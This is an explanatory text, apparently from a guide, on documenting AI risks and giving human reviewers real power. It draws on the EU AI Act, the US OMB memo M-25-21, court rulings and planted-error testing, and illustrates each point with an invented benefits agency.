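1. Eliminate or reduce the risk through the system's design, as far as is technically feasible.
2. Control the risks that design cannot eliminate.
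3. Give deployers the information they need and, where appropriate, training.

Human review is a control, so an auditor who reads the invented agency's entry should ask whether anyone tried to change the design first. For example, the income of a claimant paid every four weeks appears to double in one month of the year. The provider could remove this error for everyone paid that way by correcting the rule that causes it, whereas a reviewer would have to notice it in each file. Telling the reviewer about four-weekly pay is the weakest measure, because it works only if she remembers.

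The provider must judge the residual risk acceptable for each hazard and for the system as a whole. The Act does not define "acceptable" in numbers, but it requires the provider to test the system against metrics and thresholds set beforehand, and to consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups.

Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or technical information. It does not cover a shortage of reviewers at the invented agency, so the provider's file could be complete without mentioning it. The agency therefore needs its own register, even if the provider keeps an excellent one.

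### Technical documentation and logs

Under Article 11, a provider must prepare technical documentation before it puts a high-risk system on the market or into service, and then keep it up to date. According to the European Commission's text of *Annex IV*, the file must cover:

- the system's purpose, version and main design choices, including trade-offs
- the origin and selection of the training data
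- its accuracy, overall and for particular groups
- foreseeable unintended outcomes and the human oversight the system needs
- test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible
- later changes and the plan for monitoring the system in use.

If the hypothetical agency's system turned out to wrongly flag members of a minority at more than twice the rate of everyone else, an authority could use the file to find out whether the provider knew this before selling the system.

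Smaller firms may use a simplified form, and the European Commission's text of *Article 11* now extends this option to companies somewhat above the usual size limit for small and medium-sized businesses. This saves them work, but a firm's size does not reliably indicate how many people its system affects, since a company with twenty employees could supply every benefits office in a country.

Logs add a record of what the system did to the provider's documentation of what it built and expected. Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can spot risks and monitor its operation. The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places. Those logs must include when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced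 a match and the people who verified the match.

For a benefits system, the provider and deployer have to work out what to log. The hypothetical agency should ask for the log to include the software version, the flag and the reasons for it, the time the reviewer opened the file, her decision and any later reversal. Without the time she opened each file, nobody could tell whether she had confirmed forty flags in ten minutes. Because such a log is also a form of employee monitoring, the agency should tell her about it and limit what managers may use it for.

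### Checklists and safety cases

A safety case explains why a system is safe enough for a particular use. It consists of a claim, an argument for the claim, and evidence for each step of the argument. A checklist, by contrast, records whether particular measures exist. Nuclear power, offshore oil and railway companies used safety cases long before anyone applied them to AI.

The invented agency might claim that fewer than 500 claimants a year lose a payment through a wrong flag. For the argument to succeed, four things have to be true:

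| Step in the argument | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The system produces no more than 2,000 wrong flags a year | An independent re-check of a sample of flagged claims |
| No payment stops without a reviewer's decision | Logs, and a failed attempt to bypass her |
| She catches more than three-quarters of the wrong flags | The test due on 1 June |
| She will have time to keep doing so | Staff rotas and daily case numbers |

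The third step has no evidence yet, so the claim remains unproven however good the rest is. A checklist would hide this gap, because someone would already have ticked "human review".

Safety cases take longer to write and need expert readers. The people writing them may also be tempted to look only for evidence in favour, since the purpose is to show that something is safe. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and all fourteen people aboard died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry concluded in 2009 that the people preparing it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as a paper exercise.

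A checklist takes less work than a safety case, allows comparison between systems and can include questions that the author of a safety case would rather avoid. An organisation with fifty systems could reasonably complete a checklist for each and write safety cases only for those that can do serious harm, such as taking away someone's income. It should then ask somebody outside the project to challenge the argument in each safety case.

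### The US rules for high-impact AI

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) orders US federal agencies to put safeguards around "high-impact" AI and document them. It is memorandum M-25-21 from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which Russell Vought directs. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action that significantly affects things such as someone's rights, health or access to public services. Agencies must presume that certain uses qualify, including detecting benefit fraud. If the invented agency were a US federal body, its system would be presumed high-impact.

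M-25-21 has seven minimum practices for high-impact uses:

1. Test the system before deployment.
2. Complete an impact assessment.
3. Monitor performance and harmful effects.
4. Train the people who operate the system.
5. Provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe.
6. Offer affected people timely human review and an appeal, where appropriate.
7. Collect feedback from users and the public, and use it.

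The impact assessment has several features of a good register entry. The agency must compare the AI with its existing process, describe possible harms and planned mitigations, and schedule reassessments. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system then reviews the assessment. The reviewer's comments go to the official who decides whether to accept the risk, and that official signs.

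Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the practices in place and document them, and they must stop using high-impact AI that does not comply. Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt if they meet certain conditions. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system, with written reasons, if following it would increase risk overall or seriously impede critical operations. The officer must recertify each waiver every year, and the agency must publish a summary. The memorandum creates no rights for the public, so someone harmed by a non-compliant system probably could not enforce it.

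Agencies publish much less than they have to document. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) has nine questions about risk, which agencies must answer only for high-impact uses in full operation. Seven are multiple choice. A fully completed entry can show that an agency tested its system, but no question covers what the test found, how often the system is wrong or who accepted the risk.

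### What US agencies had recorded by 2026

Forty-one federal agencies listed more than 3,600 AI uses in their 2025 inventories and classed 445 as high-impact. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), an analysis of these inventories by the think tank Brookings, found that more than 85 per cent of the deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required risk information. Brookings published that figure on 15 April, so it may not reflect updates agencies made around the deadline.

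AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a register built from OMB's data, gives counts for each safeguard. Agencies gave no answer for about seven in ten high-impact uses, but that share includes uses not yet deployed, for which OMB did not require an answer. A fairer measure counts only the uses for which agencies answered.

| Safeguard | Uses with an answer | In place | In progress | Not applicable |
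|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | 127 | 45 | 82 | 0 |
| Impact assessment | 128 | 37 | 91 | 0 |
| Independent review | 127 | 37 | 90 | 0 |
| Ongoing monitoring | 127 | 40 | 87 | 0 |
| Appeal process | 128 | 16 | 78 | 34 |

Only one in eight of these uses had an established appeal process. Brookings found that some entries for systems already operating gave the answer "in progress", which would be reasonable for a system still in development. The agencies supplied all the answers themselves, and nobody has audited them.

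For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, the news site FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to meet the deadline and found very uneven results. The Department of Veterans Affairs had answered all nine questions for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, and had moved four others back to development or retired them. NASA said its only high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but its own inventory listed the monitoring as unfinished and the independent review as not completed. The Departments of Justice and Homeland Security, which had reported 114 and 55 high-impact uses, had not posted updates.

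FedScoop found hardly any waivers. Its one example was at the Department of Energy, which waived independent review for a document-search tool. The department did not class the tool as high-impact, so the tool did not need a waiver.

Agencies could avoid the requirements more easily by deciding that a use was not high-impact after all. The Department of Energy did this with two Copilot tools, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it with a records system. Across the government, agencies listed 110 uses that they had presumed to be high-impact and then ruled out, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Many said the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision.

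Some of these judgments are surely right, because a general office assistant seldom decides anyone's case. But agencies apply the test inconsistently. Brookings found that Immigration and Customs Enforcement removed the label when the output was not the principal basis for a decision, while Customs and Border Protection, in the same department, kept it for uses where the output was not the sole basis. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI rules, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process.

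The invented agency could use the same wording to argue, as it might under the GDPR, that its reviewer makes the decision. If nobody challenged that argument, the agency could rely on an untested human review to avoid its duty to test the system.

The rules have since become looser in places. In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI that helps evaluate job applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). A new Department of Homeland Security policy lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, even bans on particular uses, according to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026). In September, however, the inspector general of the Small Business Administration, which had reported no high-impact uses, called for better classification,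 according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

Poor records predate these rules and also occur under others. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 agency inventories it examined for fiscal year 2022. In Australia, a report covered by Region (2026) recommended changing the standard for government AI transparency statements so that agencies could no longer comply "formally" without giving meaningful information.

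### Publication and confidentiality

The strongest argument for publishing records is that outsiders can check them. FedScoop could compare NASA's statement with NASA's inventory only because both were public. The EU's technical documentation, by contrast, is written for authorities and the bodies that certify products. A claimant who suspects a system discriminates would not normally see the accuracy figures for her group.

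There are good reasons to withhold some information. If the hypothetical agency published the exact pattern of wages that triggers a flag, a fraudster could avoid it. Records can also contain personal data, details of security weaknesses or a supplier's trade secrets. Staff may also write less frankly about a risk if they expect their words to be published.

OMB lets agencies withhold material that the law protects but requires them to publish the rest of the entry. They may not withhold anything to hide inefficiency or lawbreaking, or to avoid embarrassment. The invented agency could likewise publish the estimate of 2,000 wrongly stopped payments, the target, the test date and, later, the result, while showing the detection rules only to an independent auditor.

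In the US inventory, blank fields seem to be a bigger problem than secrecy. AI Analytics reports that agencies declined to give details for 24 entries, fewer than one in a hundred, though that count excludes any uses they left out of the public file. Published information can also be wrong, as when Amsterdam left a disproved claim about Smart Check in the public register.

### Whether paperwork replaces safety

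Critics of documentation rules argue that filling in forms takes time away from testing systems, and that a completed form makes everyone feel safer than they are. Amsterdam's assessments and approvals did not predict how Smart Check would perform. In the US, relabelling a system took less effort than testing it. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2026), a digital rights group, described the first year of M-25-21 as "progress on paper, but gaps in practice".

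Nobody can audit safeguards that were never written down. Friedler noticed that the Department of Veterans Affairs had published more about its safeguards in 2024 than in 2025. She told FedScoop that the department might still be taking the same care, but she was much less confident of this because she could no longer see what it was doing. An inspector, a judge or a new head of department would be in the same position if the safeguards had not been recorded.

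Both arguments are sound, and none of the American reviews measured whether agencies with fuller records harm fewer people. The evidence supports keeping records but gives little reason to make them longer. A field is worth filling in if someone will act on the answer. The invented agency's test result is worth recording because a failure on 1 June changes what happens to claimants' money.

An auditor can often tell from the register that people have stopped using it. Typical signs are that every residual risk is "low", several systems share the same paragraph, the named owner left a year ago, or test dates have passed with no results entered. A register that hasn't changed since launch is also suspicious, because a system that handles 100,000 claims a year will almost certainly have produced some surprises. The auditor should ask for one example of an entry that changed a decision, such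 as by delaying a launch or adding a reviewer, and look for evidence that the change happened.

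## Giving a person real power to supervise an AI system

In its risk register, the fictional benefits agency relies on a reviewer to catch more than three-quarters of the wrong flags. She can do this only if the agency gives her the means, such as enough time to read each file and the right to release a claim even when her manager would prefer to stop it.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

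In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues argue that an overseer is effective if she meets four conditions.

*Causal power* means that the overseer can change what the system does or what happens as a result. She lacks it if the stop button is broken or her colleagues ignore her overrides. How much she needs depends on the setting. Someone overseeing a factory robot may need to halt it at once, while someone overseeing software that assesses university applications may only need to disregard its advice and report the problem.

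*Epistemic access* means that she knows enough to recognise a risk and choose a response. At the invented agency, she needs to know how often flags are wrong and what four-weekly wages look like in a file, but not the details of how the provider trained the model.

*Self-control* means the supervisor can decide on an action and carry it out. She can lose it through lack of sleep or in a job so uneventful that anyone's mind would wander, such as watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles.

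An overseer has *fitting intentions* if she wants to reduce the risk while giving proper weight to other interests. An overseer who met only the first three conditions could do deliberate harm. For example, a racist overseer in university admissions could override the system whenever it ranked a person of colour highly.

These conditions are a definition, and Sterz and colleagues did not test whether organisations that meet them prevent more harm. They are most useful for explaining why oversight failed. If the reviewer confirms a wrong flag, the agency can ask whether she was allowed to release the claim, whether the file showed the error, whether she was too tired to notice it and whether she had a reason to overlook it. Each cause needs a different fix. More training, for instance, will not help a reviewer who has no authority to release claims.

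### What Articles 14 and 26 require

In the European Commission's text of the AI Act, *Article 14* requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

| Condition | What the provider must enable the overseer to do | What the deployer must ensure |
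|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Disregard, override or reverse an output, decline to use the system, and halt it safely | Authority |
| Epistemic access | Understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it and interpret its output | Competence and training |
| Self-control | Remain aware of automation bias | Support, if that includes enough time and rest |
| Fitting intentions | No direct equivalent | No direct equivalent |

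Sterz and colleagues call the list in Article 14 a loose collection and point out that it covers the system's output but not its input. A reviewer at the invented agency could therefore understand that a flag means "income too high" and still miss the error because she can't see the wage entries behind the flag.

The list also singles out automation bias, although exhaustion and low motivation can be just as harmful. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal consequences of naming this one bias. A duty to keep overseers aware of it is hard to enforce, because proving that bias affected a decision usually requires knowing what an unbiased person would have decided.

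Neither article specifies how many cases an overseer may handle or how long she should have for each. The provider's instructions can require a trained person to review every flag, and the deployer must then find the staff. Companies often point to an organisation chart as proof of oversight, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A chart shows who reports to whom, but an auditor would learn more from the overseer's training record, her written authority to override the system and her caseload.

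Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Suppose each person wrongly accepts 10 per cent of false matches. If their mistakes were unrelated, the two together would accept only 1 per cent. But the same blurred photograph may mislead both, and the second person may simply agree if she can see the first one's answer. The figure would then be much closer to 10 per cent.

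EU or national law can lift the rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where legislators consider it disproportionate. In these settings, a false match can lead to someone's arrest or removal from the country.

### Which decisions wait for approval

Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, propose matching the form of oversight to the risk. In a clinical trial, for example, software could process reports of non-serious side effects by itself and pass the difficult ones to a person on the loop. A researcher in the loop would confirm the software's choice of participants, and a human in command would have the final say on predictions about patients' safety.

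Risk is a sensible starting point, but a deployer also has to consider what happens while a decision is waiting. Suppose the invented agency, which receives about 100 flags a week, has only one reviewer and she is ill for a week. The agency could say it has a human in the loop whether payments continue until she decides or stop as soon as the system raises a flag. If they continue, no claimant loses money, though the agency may pay some irregular claims for a week longer. If they stop, about 40 households whose claims are in order have to wait for their money until she recovers.

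Sending everything to a person can also leave too little time for hard cases. One way to select them is conformal prediction, in which the system proposes a set of possible answers. Its designers choose how likely the set must be to contain the right answer, say 95 per cent. If the set has only one answer, the system goes ahead, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which restricting people to the set's answers made their decisions more accurate on certain tasks.

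The method would suit the invented agency's post room better than its payment decisions. At 95 per cent, up to one set in twenty may leave out the right answer, and if such a set has only one answer, nobody reviews the mistake.

### What the overseer sees and when

An overseer can find an error only if the relevant information is available and she notices it and interprets it correctly. Gaube and colleagues illustrate this with a system that transcribes recorded job interviews and scores each applicant's fit from 0 to 100 per cent. Poor sound makes the transcripts less accurate, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, and this can lower their scores. A hiring manager who saw only a score of 40 per cent would have no reason to doubt it. The manager in the example therefore has a tool that flags poor audio and transcription errors, and she can ignore the score and assess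 the applicant herself.

The order in which an overseer receives information also matters. Someone who sees a high risk score before reading a defendant's file tends to notice the facts that fit the score, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Sterz and colleagues suggest showing the output only after the overseer has formed her own view. Making her think about the case for a while before she decides seems to reduce anchoring somewhat, although people find such systems less acceptable.

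Hiding the system's output from the reviewer would be difficult at the invented agency, because she receives only flagged files and so knows what it concluded. The agency could withhold the reasons for each flag until she has recorded her own view, and mix some unflagged claims in with the flagged ones. Reviewing 100 unflagged claims at 30 minutes each would take 50 hours and reveal only about one irregular claim that the system had missed, so the main reason to include them would be to keep her judgment independent of the system's.

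### How much time each case gets

Reviewing the invented agency's 5,000 flags a year takes 2,500 hours at 30 minutes each. A reviewer there has 1,250 hours a year for casework after holidays, training and other duties, so the agency needs two reviewers, because one would have only 15 minutes for each flag.

An agency that can afford only one reviewer could instead have her spend 30 minutes on each of 2,500 randomly chosen flags and keep paying the other 2,500 claimants. The agency would lose money, because about 1,500 of those unreviewed claims would be irregular. If it halved her time to 15 minutes a case to cover every flag, claimants would bear the cost of any additional wrong flags she missed. The agency would have to test her at that pace to find out how many more she misses, because a good result at 30 minutes would not show this.

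Averages are also a poor basis for daily quotas. One file may take five minutes and the next two hours, and a reviewer with a quota of 20 files a day will be tempted to confirm the long one without reading it. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting outputs quickly.

Someone should therefore have the power to reduce the workload. In air traffic control, supervisors can split a busy sector of airspace so that no controller handles too many aircraft. The head of claims review at the invented agency could likewise limit the number of new flags on days when a reviewer is away.

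### Who may stop the system

The reviewer can release one claim, but a fault that affects hundreds of claims needs someone who can act on the system itself. Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into three layers. Real-time oversight deals with individual outputs, ideally before they cause harm. Systemic oversight looks for patterns over a longer period and can lead to retraining or redesign. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. The invented agency could assign them like this:

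| Layer | Overseer | What she monitors | What she may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Reviewer | The flagged file in front of her | Release the claim and report a suspected fault |
| Systemic | Data analyst | Totals by week, district and group of claimants | Pause new flags and have the provider correct a rule |
| Compliance | Compliance officer | Whether reviews, logs and complaints meet legal requirements | Suspend the system and notify the authorities |

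Their documentation template turns this division into a written plan. An organisation first describes the task, the AI system, the people who use it and the setting they work in. For each layer, it then sets out the purpose of oversight, the overseers' skills, authority, tools and reporting lines, and how they monitor, assess risk, decide and intervene. Organisations may leave out parts that do not apply.

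In the completed template for the hiring system, the hiring manager may ignore a score, while a technician or a compliance officer may stop the scoring altogether. But the template does not give a level of error at which they should stop it, and leaves that decision to their training and discretion. A technician who has to justify halting recruitment may well wait for another month of data.

The invented agency could set a limit in advance. If its reviewers were perfect, they would find about 40 wrong flags in every 100. Chance alone would produce a week with 50 or more once or twice a year, but a week with 55 or more only about once a decade. The analyst could therefore pause the system at 55 with few false alarms. A week in which the reviewers released only ten claims should also worry her, because it is more likely that they have stopped reading the files than that the system has suddenly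 improved.

Article 14 requires that overseers be able to halt the system "in a safe state", where appropriate and proportionate. At the invented agency, a safe halt would mean that payments continue while reviewers work through the waiting files. In other settings it takes more planning, since switching off an automated insulin pump could itself endanger the patient.

Under Article 26, if the deployer has reason to think that using a system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay. The agency should decide beforehand who can order the suspension when the director is away.

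### Protecting an overseer who disagrees

McClune (2026) argues in *AI’s human in the loop means you* that the AI Act requires someone who can override the system, but workplaces penalise the person who does. Hers is an opinion column, but the incentives she describes are easy to create by accident. Sterz and colleagues give the example of an overseer who has to file a report after each override, and who may accept an output she believes is wrong if she expects to have trouble explaining the override.

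Paperwork also takes time. At the invented agency, a five-minute override form would take up a third of the 15 minutes a reviewer has for each case. A fairer rule would require a short reason for every decision, whether the reviewer confirms the flag or releases the claim. Confirming would then take as much effort as disagreeing, and the agency would have a record of both.

Conflicting duties are harder to remove. A hiring manager may be responsible both for correcting unfair scores and for inviting only the strongest candidates. If she can correct a suspected unfairness only by inviting people with lower scores, she fails at one duty by carrying out the other. The invented agency would create the same conflict if it judged its reviewer by how much money she saved, because every claim she released would count against her.

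To protect her, the agency could put in writing that her decision stands unless a named senior colleague reverses it and gives reasons. It could also let her report a fault directly to the compliance officer, and promise not to use her override rate in her appraisal. The rate is still useful for checking the system, but if a manager sets a target for overrides, staff will meet it whether or not the flags are wrong.

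An overseer's good intentions also depend on the job. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on design workshops, accepts that designers may be unable to stop someone with bad intentions from overseeing badly, but suggests that satisfying work makes good intentions more likely. For example, a reviewer has more reason to open the next file after hearing that a claimant kept her home because of a released claim.

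### When human involvement counts in law

Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, an organisation cannot avoid the article by fabricating human involvement. Oversight must be meaningful and carried out by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data.

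In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on it. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision. The court reasoned that accepting this argument would leave a gap in legal protection, because the company that knew how the score worked would not be the one that decided.

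The judgment makes a human signature at the end of the process a weaker defence. If the invented agency bought its flags from an outside company and its reviewer confirmed nearly all of them, a claimant could argue that the flag was the real decision. The court did not say what share of decisions must follow a score before a bank "draws strongly" on it. A high share does not by itself prove strong reliance, since a careful reviewer would confirm most flags from a very accurate system. At the invented agency, however, a perfect reviewer would confirm only 60 per cent of flags, so a rate of 99 per cent would be hard to defend.

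In a case brought by Uber drivers, Uber argued that there was a human in the loop when it dismissed them. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined what the reviewers had done and found in April 2023 that the reviews were "only a symbolic act", according to *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), a summary by Eurofound, the EU's agency for working conditions. The court also held that Uber could not cite trade secrets to withhold information relevant to explaining the decisions. In October 2023 a court found that Uber had failed to comply and ordered it to pay 584,000 euros in penalties, plus 4,000 euros for each further day of non-compliance.

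An organisation that relies on human involvement therefore needs evidence of it. The invented agency's log would record how long the reviewer spent on each file and what she decided, but the agency should also be able to show what she read and what she was allowed to change. She also has to be involved before the decision is made. An appeal heard by a person three weeks after a payment has stopped may be a valuable safeguard, but the original decision was still automated.

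The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces the general restriction on solely automated significant decisions with permission to make them, provided that the organisation tells people about the decision and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest it. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. Ministers can specify in regulations what does or does not count as meaningful.

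British organisations now have less reason to pretend that a person made an automated decision. An openly automated decision with a quick and serious review may sometimes serve a claimant better than a reviewer who confirms every flag. However, an organisation that still claims meaningful human involvement can avoid the safeguards for automated decisions, so the quality of the review still matters.

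The EU may loosen its rule as well. The European Commission wants to move away from the general ban and make automated decisions easier, according to AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that an early draft from the member states appeared to drop the changes to Article 22. The member states agreed their negotiating position on the wider package in October 2026, and White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they had yet to negotiate with the other EU institutions. Article 22 applies as it stands until those negotiations produce a new law.

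### Blame for failures the overseer could not prevent

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named the "moral crumple zone" after the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Her term describes a person who takes the blame when an automated system they barely controlled fails. Gaube and colleagues warn that organisations and designers can shift responsibility onto overseers in this way. Overseers become easier to blame when a company prominently advertises that a human supervises its system.

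Sterz and colleagues judge whether blame is fair by asking whether the person is morally responsible for the outcome, which requires that she had causal power, epistemic access and self-control. Several people can meet these conditions and share responsibility. Legal liability follows its own rules, which differ between countries and areas of law.

Suppose the reviewer at the invented agency had 15 minutes to check a file in which the system had counted one wage twice, and she confirmed the flag. She had the authority to release the claim, but without a payslip she had no realistic way of knowing that she should. The manager who left the second post vacant knew how little time she had, and the provider could have tested the rule on claimants paid every four weeks. They bear more responsibility than she does. Much of the blame would be hers if she had been given 30 minutes and a payslip showing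 the error, but had confirmed the flag without opening the file.

Overseers seem to sense whether they have real power. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. Their judgment was probably fair. But an overseer who feels that her decisions make no difference may stop trying, so an organisation that gives her no real choice also risks losing her attention.

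Records can protect the reviewer after a failure. Article 26 requires deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Six months may be too short for a claimant who discovers the error late, or for a reviewer whose employer blames her a year later. The invented agency should keep the log of a disputed case and the staffing figures for that week until the dispute is over. An investigator should look at those figures before interviewing the reviewer.

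## Testing whether human reviewers catch mistakes

The invented benefits agency has until 1 June to find out whether its reviewers catch more than three-quarters of the system's wrong flags. It cannot measure this from their ordinary work, because nobody yet knows which of last month's files contained a wrong flag. The agency therefore plants test files with known answers among the real ones. Airports check baggage screeners similarly, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

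### What to measure

A reviewer can make a mistake by confirming a wrong flag or by releasing a claim that the system flagged correctly, and the agency has to measure both kinds of mistake.

Suppose the invented agency plants 100 wrong flags and its reviewers catch 50. They also release 10 per cent of the correct flags in the test. If they do equally well all year, the 5,000 flags turn out like this:

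| A year at the invented agency | Payment stopped | Claim released | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Correct flags | 2,700 | 300 | 3,000 |
| Total | 3,700 | 1,300 | 5,000 |

The reviewers stop 3,700 payments, 1,000 of them (27 per cent) wrongly. Without the reviewers, the system would have stopped 2,000 payments wrongly, so they halve the number of wrongful stops but miss the register's target of fewer than 500.

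An override rate is much easier to collect, because it doesn't require knowing the correct answers. The invented agency's rate is 26 per cent (1,300 of 5,000). But a reviewer who released 26 per cent of claims at random would have the same rate. She would release 520 wrong flags and 780 correct ones. Of the 3,700 payments she stopped, 1,480 (40 per cent) would be stopped wrongly, the same share as if nobody had reviewed the flags.

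A change in the override rate is just as ambiguous. If it fell from 26 to 15 per cent, the provider might have improved the system, or the reviewers might have stopped reading. An agency that knows how often the system errs can learn something from an extreme rate. Reviewers who overrode 1 per cent of flags would release at most 50 claims, so they would miss at least 1,950 wrong flags.

Langer, Dachselt and colleagues (2026), reporting on the Dagstuhl seminar, propose measuring how many errors overseers detect and how many they override. These numbers can differ, for example when a reviewer notices a doubtful wage entry but still confirms the flag because she expects trouble from her manager. If the test form has a box for doubts, the agency can see whether she missed the error or didn't dare to act on it.

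### Sensitivity and response bias

Signal detection theory separates two reasons why people miss things. A radar operator may be unable to tell an aircraft from a flock of birds, or he may tell them apart fairly well but raise the alarm only when he is almost certain. Psychologists call the ability to tell them apart *sensitivity* and the readiness to raise the alarm *response bias*. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who check AI output for inaccuracy and unfairness.

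For a reviewer, sensitivity is how well she distinguishes wrong flags from correct ones, and response bias is how readily she releases a claim when she is unsure. The usual measure of sensitivity is

d′ = z(share of wrong flags released) − z(share of correct flags released)

where z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. At the invented agency, z(50 per cent) is 0 and z(10 per cent) is −1.28, so d′ is 1.28. Someone releasing claims at random scores 0.

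The agency can use the formula to calculate what would happen if the same reviewers became more willing to release claims without getting better at spotting errors. The figures are based on the assumption that the reviewers' impressions of wrong flags and of correct flags each follow a bell curve, and that the two curves are equally wide.

| Reviewers at the invented agency | Wrong flags caught | Correct flags released | d′ | Payments wrongly stopped | Irregular claims released |
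|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing at random | 26% | 26% | 0 | 1,480 | 780 |
| As tested | 50% | 10% | 1.28 | 1,000 | 300 |
| Readier to release | 75% | 27% | 1.28 | 500 | about 820 |
| Better at spotting errors | 75% | 10% | 1.96 | 500 | 300 |

Telling reviewers to give claimants the benefit of the doubt would spare about 500 households a year, but the agency would also pay about 520 more irregular claims. The director decides whether to accept that trade-off. To spare those households without paying more irregular claims, the agency has to make errors easier to see, for example by putting the payslip in the file.

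### Running a planted-error test

The agency first needs files whose correct outcome is beyond reasonable dispute. Good candidates are old claims that an investigation or appeal settled, with names and other identifying details changed. Two experienced caseworkers who won't take the test should work through each file separately, and the agency should drop any file on which they disagree.

The test also needs correct flags, because otherwise a reviewer who recognised the planted files would know to reject every flag in them. The invented agency could add 150 correct flags to its 100 wrong ones, matching its usual ratio of three correct flags to two wrong ones. At 30 minutes each, the 250 files would take 125 hours to review, a twentieth of the time the agency spends on flags in a year.

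Reviewers should know that the agency runs such tests, but not which files are test files. The test files should arrive in the normal queue over several weeks, so that reviewers handle them at their normal speed and on both good and bad days. The agency must make sure that a decision on a test file cannot stop a real payment.

A test with 100 planted wrong flags gives only an estimate of the share that reviewers catch. For a score of 50, the 95 per cent interval runs from roughly 40 to 60. Over a year, the invented agency's reviewers would therefore let through between about 800 and 1,200 wrong flags, so they miss the target even at the lower figure. A score of 76 would count as a success in the register, but its interval runs from about 67 to 83, so the true catch rate could still be below 75 per cent. The reviewers would have to catch about 84 for the whole interval to lie above 75.

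An average can also hide a large difference between two people. If one of the invented agency's two reviewers caught 35 of her 50 planted flags and the other caught 15 of 50, the agency should find out what the first does differently before changing anything for both.

Reviewers may be good at finding errors the agency thought to plant, such as wages counted twice, but poor at finding faults nobody has anticipated. An independent caseworker should therefore also re-examine a random sample of real files after the reviewers have decided them.

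Planted-error tests work best for errors of fact. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the provider and the deployer may interpret fairness differently, for example in hiring. If they do, a test has no agreed correct answers. A planted-error test can show that reviewers confirm too many wrong flags, but it cannot prove why they confirmed a particular one. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that, for now, expert testimony is the only workable way to prove that automation bias influenced a decision.

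The EU has no standard test that the agency could adopt. Langer, Lazar and Baum say the standards for checking compliance with the AI Act's oversight requirements are still being developed.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the best-known explanation for a poor result. Researchers divide its effects into errors of commission and errors of omission. A reviewer at the invented agency makes an error of commission when she stops a payment because the system flagged it, although the payslip in the file shows that the flag is wrong. An error of omission happens when nobody acts because the system raised no alarm. Caseworkers could make this error with the agency's 1,000 irregular but unflagged claims if they assumed that a claim without a flag was in order.

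People also make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, which is the tendency to ignore a system's advice after seeing it err, even when the advice is better than their own judgment. A reviewer with this tendency would dismiss too many correct flags.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reviews the research on automation bias and algorithm aversion. Complex tasks and time pressure seem to increase overreliance, while having to answer to others for a decision reduces it. Much of the evidence on automation bias comes from cockpits, control rooms and medical diagnosis, where a correct answer exists and a person could in principle find it. Algorithm aversion shows up more in forecasting, such as predicting sales or whether a defendant will be rearrested, where even the best forecaster is often wrong.

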